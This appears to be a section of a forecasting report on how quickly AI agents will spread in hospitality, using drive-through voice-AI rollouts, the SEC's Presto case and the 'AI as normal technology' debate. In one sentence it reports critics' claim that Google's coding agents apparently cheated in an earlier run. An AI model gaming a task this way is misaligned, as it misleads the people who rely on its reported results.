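### Chat tools and agents

All the adoption figures so far mix chat tools with agents. The Census Bureau's broad question listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI, next to machine learning and voice recognition, so a hotel with a chatbot on its website and a hotel whose agent issues refunds both answered yes. The share of firms that run agents is therefore much less certain than the share that use AI, and it must be lower. In the h2c survey, hotel chains named autonomous agents and AI booking channels as their priorities for the next two years, which suggests that most were not yet using them. Their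 main worries were liability for an agent's mistakes and protection of guests' data. More than half cited a lack of expertise and training as a barrier, and some also had trouble connecting AI to their existing systems.

AI companies' records show in more detail how businesses use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. OpenAI employs or paid all the researchers, and the data cover only its own customers, but they record actual use rather than what people remember. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using it more. The British average of 1.6 technologies does not measure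 this rapid growth in use within firms.

Almost all of that growth came from chat. OpenAI includes Codex, an agent that writes and runs code, in the same package, but ChatGPT and other non-agent tools generated the overwhelming majority of the output. Workers mainly used them to write documents, solve technical problems and draft messages. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. In a hotel, that pattern would make junior office staff the heaviest users, rather than the managers who decide whether an agent may access the booking system.

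Hotels also look unlike the typical early customer. Among American public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the other companies. Firms with more buildings and equipment per employee were generally less likely to adopt, after Chatterji and colleagues controlled for size and other financial characteristics. A company that owns its hotels has far more property per employee than one that only manages or franchises them, which is another reason to expect brands to adopt AI before owners do.

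Appel and colleagues came closer to measuring delegation. In 2025 they compared conversations in Anthropic's chat product, Claude, with requests that businesses sent to the same models from their own software. They classed a use as automation if the user handed over a task and made few further contributions, and as augmentation if the user and the model worked on it together. About 77% of the business requests were automation, compared with about half of the chats. Automation is a broader category than agent use, so the 77% is not the share of business use that came from agents. For example, a program that sends every guest review to a model and receives back "positive" or "negative" counts as automation, but it takes one step and changes nothing outside itself.

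However, the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had improved or because people had learned to trust them. The cause matters for a forecast because improvements in the models reach every hotel at once, while trust has to grow in each one.

Appel and colleagues also found that firms' use depended more on what the models could do than on price, and that complex tasks required a lot of background information. They expect the cost of modernising data to hold some firms back. A hotel has this problem if only its receptionist knows the exceptions to its rules, whatever its AI subscription costs. Taking a food order needs far less background, because the menu is short and the customer is there to correct mistakes. This helps to explain why restaurant chains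 tried voice AI at the drive-through before hotels gave agents full access to their records.

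## Voice AI at restaurant drive-throughs

Restaurant chains have used AI agents to take drive-through orders, a multi-step task, since about 2021. McDonald's began testing voice ordering that year, ended the test in 2024, and plans to install a new system in its American restaurants from 2027. According to PYMNTS, drive-throughs account for 70% of McDonald's US sales. Smaller chains already run such agents at hundreds of sites. The business surveys mix chat tools with agents, but this history covers one kind of agent in one trade, and it includes failed attempts.

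### What the agent does

When a driver stops at the speaker, the agent greets them and turns their speech into text. It matches the words to items on the menu, asks about anything missing, such as the size of a drink, and enters the order in the till, which passes it to the kitchen. According to Techlicious (2026), the agent at McDonald's also handles changes and special requests, then shows the order and the total on a screen before asking the driver to pull ahead. Most systems also suggest an extra item. If the agent gets stuck, a worker with a headset takes over. The share of orders in which this happens is the handover rate. A restaurant whose agent hands over one order in three still needs a worker ready to take over.

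Matching a customer's words to the menu is the hard part. On its web page *Transforming the Ordering Experience*, Wendy's lists noise inside the car, regional dialects and made-to-order requests among the difficulties, and says there are millions of ways to order from its menu. In a 2026 test, one customer wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal. The agent recognized the word "chili" but apparently added it as an extra and kept the fries, so the customer paid for both.

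Orders can also go to the wrong car when two lanes merge before the window. The fried-chicken chain Bojangles pairs each order with a photograph of the vehicle so staff can check the match, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026).

### Five chains compared

All the site counts in the table come from the chains or their suppliers. The shares are based on about 13,600 US restaurants for McDonald's, 7,700 for Taco Bell, 5,900 for Wendy's, 850 for Bojangles and 750 for Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands with one owner. The last four totals are approximate.

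| Chain | Date | Sites with voice AI | Share of the chain's US sites | Orders in which staff stepped in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDonald's, IBM system | June 2024 | over 100 | 0.7% | about 20% in 2021 (company) |
| McDonald's, new system | June 2026 | 5 | 0.04% | about 10% (a franchisee) |
| Taco Bell | July 2026 | over 890 | about 12% | 30% (mystery shoppers) |
| Bojangles | October 2026 | nearly 500 | nearly 60% | 3% (mystery shoppers) |
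| Checkers and Rally's | March 2027 (planned) | over 360 | nearly half | halved since January 2026 (company) |
| Wendy's | early 2025 | over 100 | about 2% | 33% (mystery shoppers) |

Bojangles has gone furthest with voice AI. Its agent, Bo-Linda, takes more than a million orders a week, and the chain plans to add the agent to another 100 restaurants by mid-2027, which would put it in about 70% of the chain's locations. The agent at Checkers and Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month and can switch between English and Spanish within one order, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

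Taco Bell has voice AI at the most sites, but in a much smaller share of its chain. Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, reported that over 890 restaurants in 38 states were using it in July 2026. The figure was still "more than 890" in October, so either the expansion had paused or the company was repeating an old number.

Wendy's began using voice AI at four restaurants in 2023 and had it at just over 100 by early 2025. Restaurant Business' *Wendy's is expanding its drive-thru AI test* (2025) reported a plan for 500 to 600 by the end of that year, or about a tenth of the chain. Kirk Tanner, then Wendy's chief executive, said the agent had raised the average bill and added 0.8 percentage points to profit margins at company-run restaurants. The article attributes large chains' caution to differences in dialect and ordering habits across their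 markets.

### McDonald's first and second attempts

McDonald's was the first of the very large chains to start. It bought two technology companies, built an in-house laboratory from them, and sold the laboratory to IBM in 2021, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*. IBM then ran the drive-through test. In June 2021 Chris Kempczinski, McDonald's chief executive, told investors that the system got about 85% of orders right at ten Chicago restaurants and needed staff to help with about a fifth of them. He also warned that going from ten restaurants to the whole country was a big leap.

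Three years later the test had reached only a little over 100 restaurants. Customers had posted videos of the AI's mistakes, such as adding bacon to an ice cream. *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) reported that McDonald's would remove the systems by the end of July 2024. The company said it was doing so to explore voice ordering "more broadly", and it had by then begun working with Google.

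The new agent, Archy, appeared at five restaurants in the Chicago area in June 2026. It is the voice of a larger system called ArchIQ, which also tracks stock, helps plan shifts and weighs bags to catch missing items. By late September McDonald's had committed to a US rollout starting in 2027. It puts Archy's accuracy above 90% and expects ArchIQ to free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) quotes a franchisee's account on X as reporting over a million transactions, about 90% of them completed without staff. A million transactions would average 200,000 per restaurant, which would take more than six months at a thousand orders a day, so the total may include earlier tests.

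If the 2021 and 2026 figures are comparable, the agent's errors have fallen from about 15% of orders to under 10%, and its handovers have halved. That is a modest gain given how much AI improved over those five years, but it was enough to turn an abandoned test into a national plan. Adoption can change quickly once an agent is reliable enough to save more work than it creates.

### How often staff step in

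The companies' own success rates are hard to compare. Bojangles reports a 98% success rate, which could mean that the agent finished the order or that the order was correct. The best independent evidence comes from mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and record what happens.

The handover rates for Taco Bell, Wendy's and Bojangles in the table come from The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*. They probably rest on 2025 visits by Intouch Insight (2025), a mystery-shopping company that sent shoppers to each chain 40 times. If so, Bojangles' 3% is a single order, and so is the difference between Taco Bell's 30% and Wendy's 33%. Bojangles clearly had the lowest rate, but its true rate could easily have been 10%.

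For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The agent took part in 92 of the orders and completed 77 of those alone, a handover rate of 16%. At the other 28 visits, almost a quarter of the total, a person took the whole order, perhaps because staff had switched the agent off or because the list of sites was wrong. If Taco Bell's restaurants follow the same pattern, the agent is taking orders at about 680 of the chain's 890 sites at any given time.

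Shoppers received the right order on 109 of these 120 visits (90.8%), up from 82.5% at voice-AI sites in 2025 and slightly above the 89.3% average across the 13 chains in the main study. The 120 visits include 28 that did not involve the agent. Even if staff got all 28 right, 81 of the 92 orders involving the agent (88%) were correct. The agents now appear to be about as accurate as people, though one chain in the sample seems to have changed between the two years.

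The average visit took about as long at the AI sites (5 minutes 14 seconds) as at the same brands' restaurants in the main study (5 minutes 15 seconds). Shoppers at the AI sites heard a suggestion to buy an extra item on 79.2% of visits, 20 percentage points more than at the comparison restaurants. Nearly three in ten had to repeat part of their order.

According to PYMNTS, a 2026 report by QSR Magazine, an American trade journal, found that agents at the same three chains completed only 40% of orders without an employee, double the rate a year before. Intouch's figure is 84%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, so the two must define intervention differently or one of them is mistaken. A forecaster who takes 2025 from one series and 2026 from the other will find a large but misleading fall or rise.

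### The people behind Presto's voice AI

Presto Automation, a Californian company that sold voice AI to restaurant chains, relied on workers in other countries to type in orders. Between late 2021 and early 2023, it told investors that its product completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that these rates counted an order as automatic if restaurant staff did not intervene, even if a remote worker had typed it. Mystery shoppers can't detect this remote help, although they can hear a worker break in over the speaker.

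The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the voice AI that Presto launched in September 2022. Software turned the driver's speech into text. Workers, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order, and the software read a confirmation back to the driver. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

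Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement involved no money, according to *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025). By then an investment group had bought the company's assets. The business kept its team, customers and voice product and received $18 million in new funding, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

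In this case, some restaurants that seemed to have adopted AI in 2022 and 2023 had mostly moved the order-taker abroad. A restaurant owner might not mind, because the work was no longer done on site either way. But a curve fitted to those early sites would predict that software could do the job alone sooner than it could.

The same doubt applies to later figures. The SEC found that Presto's executives knew there was some human support behind the system that another company, Hi Auto, supplied for Presto's largest customer. The case was not against Hi Auto, and the findings concern a period that ended in 2023. Hi Auto now supplies Bojangles, and one cannot tell from the chain's 98% or the shoppers' 3% whether remote workers still help.

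### Setbacks at Taco Bell and a robot hotel

Taco Bell's voice agent drew mockery in August 2025, when a video spread of a man ordering 18,000 cups of water. A person then took over the order. The agent was in more than 500 restaurants at the time. A Taco Bell executive said the company was reconsidering where to use it, since a person might do better in a busy restaurant with a long queue. Less than a year later, the number of restaurants using it had grown by more than three-quarters.

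Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, and its supplier, Omilia, now say that the agent makes staff less likely to quit. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) adds that 3.5% of accommodation and food service workers quit each month, the highest rate of any American industry, so even a small improvement would be worth having. But restaurants that received the agent first may already have had better managers and lower turnover.

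The best-known reversal in hotels was at the Henn na Hotel, which opened in southern Japan in 2015 with robots at the front desk and others to carry luggage. By early 2019 it had removed more than half of its 243 robots. Robot dolls in the bedrooms mistook snoring for requests and woke guests to ask what they wanted. The luggage robots could reach only some of the rooms, and the front-desk robots needed human help to copy passports. Staff had spent so much time looking after the robots that removing them reduced the workload.

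The operator kept some robots and later opened more hotels under the same name. A survey asking whether the hotel used robots would have recorded "yes" both before and after the hotel removed more than a hundred of them. Surveys of first use miss most such reversals, because a business that cuts back seldom gives up a technology entirely.

### Reversal and the base rate

One of the five chains, McDonald's, ended its trial and then started again. With only five chains, the true chance of abandonment could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The share that reversed also depends on whether chains or restaurants are counted, because McDonald's has nearly half of the five chains' roughly 28,800 restaurants.

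This record omits chains that tried voice AI briefly and dropped it without an announcement, so the real abandonment rate is probably higher than it looks.

Ending the IBM test in the summer of 2024 delayed McDonald's by about three years, until its planned rollout in 2027. If one chain in five has a similar delay, the average chain is delayed by only about seven months. Reversals therefore barely change a forecast's central date, but they should extend the late end of its range by several years.

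Seven years is a reasonable estimate of the time between a large chain's first restaurant test and general use. McDonald's began testing with IBM in 2021, and its 2027 rollout will not finish before 2028 even if it takes only a year. But this is only one chain, and a somewhat unusual one, because it spent some of those years waiting for software that could understand drivers, much as paper mills waited for motors that could keep their rollers synchronized. A chain that starts a trial in 2026 can buy a system that already works, so it will probably need less time. Seven years may be a reasonable estimate for agents that do tasks the software still handles badly, such as resolving a hotel guest's disputed bill.

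Head offices choose the supplier and run the first tests, but franchisees own most of the restaurants at the largest chains and have to deal with the results. In *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity*, Kempczinski (2026) tells McDonald's franchisees, suppliers and staff that the strategy is shared but they will "write the how" for their own markets. McDonald's is also offering franchisees $8.5 billion in support through 2036, including rent relief and capital for modernisation, which it would hardly need to do if it could order them to proceed.

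Saving 50 hours of labor a week at $15 an hour is worth $39,000 a year to a franchisee, who must weigh that against the fees, the new equipment and the risk of annoying customers. McDonald's is aiming for about $100,000 in extra annual cash flow per US restaurant, but that figure also includes savings on supplies and marketing. Owners have some reason for caution, because a survey of 147 executives at chains with at least 200 sites found that only about half of operators gained much from even the most widely used restaurant technologies (Gritton 2026, *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch*).

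The share of restaurants with voice AI can jump when a very large chain decides to adopt it. Between 6% and 8% of the five chains' restaurants now have it, depending on how much of its 2025 plan Wendy's carried out. If McDonald's installed Archy everywhere and the other chains changed nothing, the share would pass 50%. A smooth logistic curve fitted to the figures so far would not predict such a jump, or a chain's refusal to adopt. Betz (2026), in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, reports that Andrew Cathy, Chick-fil-A's chief executive, intends to keep people taking the orders. The chain had the slowest drive-throughs in Intouch's 2026 study but the second-highest satisfaction, at 98%, so it has little reason to change.

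### Wider duties

Taking food orders is an unusually low-risk job for an agent. Prices are fixed, and the customer can check the order on a screen before paying. A mistake usually costs a few dollars and is noticed within minutes. A hotel agent that refunds the wrong booking may cause a loss that nobody notices until the accounts close. A guest who learns how to talk it into refunds also has much more to gain than a customer who tricks a drive-through agent.

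Handover is also easier at a restaurant because a crew is always a few steps away. If a small hotel replaced its night receptionist with an agent, a handover rate of 16% would mean waking the owner for about one call in six. The hotel would need a far more reliable agent than the restaurant, or a remote service like the one Presto ran.

Restaurants also give suppliers more to learn from. The average Bojangles site with the agent handles about 2,000 orders a week, so a new fault shows up quickly. A 60-room hotel might deal with a few dozen booking changes a week, many of them unusual.

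Drive-through ordering is harder than answering hotel emails in one respect, because the agent has to understand speech over engine noise and answer within a second or two. A hotel agent replying to emails can take a minute and reread the guest's message. Hotels may therefore be able to automate written enquiries sooner than the drive-through record suggests, though they may automate refunds later than it suggests.

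The ArchIQ rollout will provide better evidence on duties beyond order-taking, because the same system also deals with stock and shifts. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) describes it as helping staff with both. Its accuracy at taking orders will not show how soon managers will let it act alone, for example by ordering more buns or sending somebody home early.

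## Whether AI agents spread like machines or like workers

People had to choose, install and learn to work with factory motors, websites, accounting systems, chat tools and drive-through voice agents. Some forecasters think AI agents will soon stop resembling tools in this respect. A capable enough agent would start work at a hotel much as a new receptionist does, so adopting one would not take twenty years. If these forecasters are right, none of those earlier technologies is the right reference class.

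### Four steps and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for comparing AI with tools in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion, which they define more narrowly than usual, is the change in procedures, organisations, laws and norms that supports its use. For a hotel, the steps might be a model that understands guests' requests, a booking agent based on it, a manager's decision to switch the agent on, and new shifts and refund rules.

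Each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. Invention depends partly on lessons from real use, as Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed. The chess program AlphaZero needed three hours of training to surpass every human player because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because their developers had to collect experience on roads. Much of what a hotel agent needs to know is also unwritten, so a developer cannot download it.

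Innovation is slow because a model that usually succeeds at a task may still be too unreliable to sell as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Adoption and diffusion move only as fast as people learn and organisations change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. From all this, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, which they call their median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough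 should change anyone's view of the thesis.

### The steam engine and the horse

In 2024 Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued for a similar timescale. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, ships and locomotives took about a hundred, and two centuries later farmers still ploughed with horses. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suits a pump but not a grindstone, so some factories used one to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. The engine also burned so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap. The number of horses in America rose at first, because goods that travelled between towns by rail still needed horses to take them to the door.

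Crawford's examples are mostly about the shortcomings of the steam engine. It was too weak, wasteful and heavy, and it never became light enough for farms, where the petrol tractor replaced the horse instead. A forecaster who expects AI to spread quickly can accept all of this and reply that AI models improve in months. The steam engine supports a forecast of decades only if agents also take decades to become good enough, or if redesigning work around the machine, the last delay on Crawford's list, takes a long time by itself. Factories with electric motors are better evidence on redesign, because the motors worked well long before most owners rearranged the floor.

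"Decades" is also a shorter time than it sounds. A reader of Crawford's essay pointed out that, under the same forecast, human work could lose most of its economic value by the time a newborn finishes graduate school.

### The capable newcomer

Another reader accepted Crawford's history but proposed immigrants as the reference class. A new technology takes decades to enter the economy, the reader argued, but an immigrant who is already educated, enterprising and familiar with the culture takes years, months or even weeks, because the newcomer looks for work and learns the rest on the job. The reader did not think the AI of 2024 could do this, and expected that doing so would require a new kind of learning algorithm. On this comparison, fast adoption would start once such a system exists.

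A third reader distinguished tools that help a worker from systems that replace one. Illustrators may spend decades mastering Photoshop, but their clients can stop hiring them in an afternoon. This reader had been looking for an artist to draw decorative initial letters for a website, which would probably have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of correspondence. The reader stopped looking the night image generators became good enough.

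The story is believable, but the purchase was unusually easy. There was one buyer, who could judge the result at a glance and would lose nothing if it was bad. A hotel that needs a picture for its Christmas menu is in the same position, but one that wants an agent to handle refunds has a harder decision, because the owner, the manager and the brand all have a say, and a mistaken refund can go unnoticed.

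Another objection is that ordinary immigrants may not integrate within months. Most can find odd jobs quickly, but few start out running a department at a large bank. The comparison with newcomers is therefore much more convincing for first use, such as how soon an agent gets its first task in a hotel, than for depth of use, such as how soon it runs the front office.

### Agents that do their own installation

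Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed a stronger version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "drop-in remote workers", agents that join a company as a new employee would, use its ordinary software and complete projects that last weeks. He thought earlier models would need so much integration work that firms would leave most of their value unused. Drop-in workers would need far less, so the economic effect could come suddenly. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, also expected capable systems to speed up their own deployment by doing some of the work involved.

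In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan called Aschenbrenner's timeline an exercise in extending trend lines. They said he treated test scores as if they measured usefulness in practice.

How much time agents could save by installing themselves depends on how much of the wait is technical work. Suppose a hotel group needs 50 weeks to put an agent to work: 40 for cleaning records, connecting programs and testing, and ten for the owners, the brand and the insurer to agree on terms. If agents do the technical part 20 times faster, it takes two weeks and the whole project takes 12, about a quarter of the original time. If the technical part instead takes 20 weeks and agreement takes 30, the same agents shorten the project only to 31 weeks, and even infinitely fast ones could not get it below 30. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The true split is unknown,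 so the speed-up could be large or small.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain to everyone involved.

### How quickly firms take on people

Hospitality ought to be an easy industry for AI agents to enter, because its businesses are always replacing staff. About 3.5% of workers quit each month, so quits alone come to about 42% of the workforce in a year, or eight people at a hotel with 20 staff. Such a hotel has a routine for new staff. A new receptionist gets a login with limited rights, watches a colleague for a few shifts, and asks the manager before making a large refund. An agent on trial can fit into the same routine.

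A hotel can take on new workers quickly because it relies on institutions that developed over generations. Schools have taught recruits to read and count, employment law determines who pays for mistakes, insurers know what damage a receptionist can cause, and former employers can give references. AI agents have some general education, but the equivalent law, insurance and references are only now taking shape.

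Firms can hire one worker much faster than they adopt a new kind of labour, as temporary work shows. A hotel can ring an agency in the morning and have an extra waiter for a wedding that evening, but the American temporary-help industry took decades to reach its present size. In a 2003 paper, the economist David Autor found that the industry grew five times as fast as overall employment over three decades. He attributed about a fifth of its growth between 1973 and 1995 to court rulings that made it riskier for firms to dismiss their own employees. The law can therefore speed up or slow down firms' adoption of a new kind of worker.

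Outsourced call centres are the closest human precedent for an agent that answers a hotel's phone. Both need the hotel's prices, access to its reservations, a script, and a rule for which calls to pass back. A call centre can start within weeks or months of signing a contract. Yet plenty of hotels still answer their own phones, although they have been able to outsource their calls for decades. Some have too few calls to interest a call centre, and others think guests want to speak to somebody who knows the building. An agent with no minimum contract could serve hotels with few calls, but it would not address the concern about knowing the building.

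Agents also differ from human newcomers in a way that favours fast adoption. Every new receptionist has to learn the reservation program, and takes that knowledge with them when they leave. A supplier can train an agent to use the program once, then copy the agent to a thousand hotels. But the supplier cannot copy knowledge of each particular hotel, and all the copies will share the same faults.

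### Which obstacles better software removes

The table sorts the obstacles in a hotel by whether a new human worker would also face them and by what a more capable agent would change.

| Obstacle | For a new human worker | Would a more capable agent remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to the booking system | None, since the screens suit people | Mostly, by writing the link or using the screens |
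| Reliability | Probation and a supervisor | Largely, but the hotel still needs proof |
| Unwritten rules of the house | Colleagues explain them over weeks | Partly, if staff answer its questions |
| Liability for mistakes | Settled law and insurance | No, though fewer mistakes would lower the cost |
| Guests who want a person | Rarely arises | Partly, if guests stop noticing or minding |
| Licences, for instance to serve alcohol | Training or a permit | No, where the law requires a person |
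| Physical work | Can carry a bag on the first day | No, without a robot |
| Agreement of owner, manager and brand | A vacancy and a wage budget | No, beyond preparing the case for it |

Integration, which greatly delayed ERP, is the obstacle most likely to shrink. Liability is harder to predict. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund, so a company may be liable for its software much as it is for its staff. This gives hotels some certainty, but it also means that a hotel bears the loss when an agent grants overly generous refunds, unless the supplier agrees to share it.

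Reports from firms suggest that both kinds of obstacle matter. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* notes that people only have to type to use a chatbot, but to use an agent they have to connect accounts, grant permissions, define the work, check results and trust the software. Will Larson, a software executive whom Willison quoted in January 2026, names three requirements for real use: knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools, and ordinary IT work. In a small company one or two people may have all three, whereas a large company needs three departments to cooperate. By that reasoning, a small hotel could adopt agents faster than a chain, but only if its owner knows about AI tools, and most owners have had little reason to learn.

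At a 2026 conference, a speaker named Shenoy contrasted impressive demonstrations, such as agents that book flights, with a property management firm of 200 people where everyday work had barely changed, according to the organiser, AI Engineer (2026). This is one example from one speaker, but the firm's business is close to hospitality.

### Long tasks and reliable ones

Comparing agents to new workers has already led to one failed forecast. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) recounts that his colleague Kevin Weil promised agents that would fill in online forms and book restaurants. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item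 from a drop-down menu. Coding agents did become useful that year, but nothing comparable appeared for other work. Code suits agents because a program can be run to see whether it works, whereas there is no similar test of whether an apology to a hotel guest was right.

Agents have improved a great deal since. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in computing fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that the agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also conceded there was growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. Drop-in workers were supposed to need this ability, among others, and agents now have it for some work.

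According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This lag would matter in a hotel. Suppose that moving a booking and refunding the difference takes ten steps, and that each goes right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent needs 99.9% on each step. An agent that checks its own work will do better than this, and so will one whose colleagues catch its mistakes, as they do for human receptionists.

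National statistics have so far fit the slow view, but they cannot distinguish it from the newcomer comparison until agents are good enough to work as newcomers, because both predict slow effects on jobs before then. In the May essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agreed with them that effects on jobs were slow, because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even occupations that seemed easy to automate were growing.

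### Replies to critics

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to people who see AI spreading at record speed is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Their guide reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. They admit they were wrong to dismiss the feeling of speed as an illusion. People once had years to think about the internet while prices fell, but now they must decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

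Thinking models are weaker evidence for slow adoption than they seem. According to the guide, use of the slow models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically between fast and slow models. People did not need years to adapt once they no longer had to make the choice themselves. The same could happen in hotels if the supplier of a property management system built an agent into an update. Receptionists would then be using an agent without anyone at the hotel having decided to adopt one, though the hotel would still have to settle what the agent may do by itself.

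Critics also dispute that slow effects would make AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes chief executives handing most big decisions to AI systems. Such a system would look much like the capable newcomer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising these systems, partly because firms will find poorly controlled AI too prone to error. Newman concludes that their forecast also depends on what managers choose, since they could drop the supervision once the agents were good enough to make that tempting.

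In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their argument about slow diffusion covers only the legitimate economy. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that many people who work on AI now expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, and expect the world to change very shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, because their view and its rival rest on different accounts of how technology affects society.

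They have also proposed a more practical test. They plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for evaluating agents, to give early warning of when agents can do transformative work in a given field. Crossing that threshold would not disprove their view, since they regard capability as necessary but not always sufficient. It would make the view much harder to defend if adoption stayed slow, because technical limits could no longer explain the delay. The weakness of their position is that "normal" covers a wide range of speeds, so almost any outcome could fit unless they state a number of years after the threshold.

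*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists observations that should make planners revise long timelines, such as agents completing software projects of several weeks by themselves and AI doing more than half of AI research. Both concern capability, so they are weak evidence of how soon hotels would use such AI. The report also cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to economic deployment. But the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and told respondents to ignore adoption, so the 69-year gap probably owes more to the wording than to a belief that adoption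 would be slow.

Hospitality offers a test of the newcomer comparison. If the comparison holds, businesses that want agents should take them on within months of the agents doing a task about as well as staff, as they do with people. If most of those businesses still had not done so five years later, with reliable agents on sale at a good price, the most likely reason would be obstacles outside the software. Drive-through ordering may be the first task where agents match staff, because their orders were already about as accurate as employees' in 2026. Independent restaurants would be better evidence than McDonald's, because no head office can install an agent for them.

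## What each reference class predicts for hotels and restaurants

All six comparisons can be used to predict when half of American accommodation and food service businesses will use AI in any function. This wording follows the Census Bureau's survey, so a café counts if its owner drafts the menu with a chatbot. Agents that carry out whole tasks are much rarer, and their spread has to be estimated separately.

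### Seven growth rates

The newest official figure for the sector comes from the Bureau's supplementary survey of November 2025 to February 2026, for which Garcia Luna reports only that fewer than 10% of businesses used AI. A reasonable working assumption is that 8% used it at the beginning of 2026, the middle of that period. That is 11.5 non-users for every user, so logistic growth from 8% to 50% takes ln(11.5)/k years, or about 2.44/k. This is a little under five years if k is 0.5 and about 24 years if k is 0.1.

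The years in the table come from unrounded growth rates.

| Reference class | What it counts | k per year | Years from 8% to 50% | Half of the sector by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss hotels' web addresses, from 1995 | Hotels | 0.91 | 2.7 | 2028 |
| Voice AI at Taco Bell, 2025–2026 | One chain's restaurants | 0.54 | 4.5 | 2030 |
| US business use of AI, 2025–2026 | Firms | 0.50 | 4.8 | 2030 |
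| Internet at work, US, 1997–2001 | Workers | about 0.3 | 8 | 2034 |
| Electric power in US factories, 1899–1929 | Power capacity | 0.14 | 17 | 2043 |
| Computers at work, US, 1984–1997 | Workers | 0.086 | 29 | 2054 |
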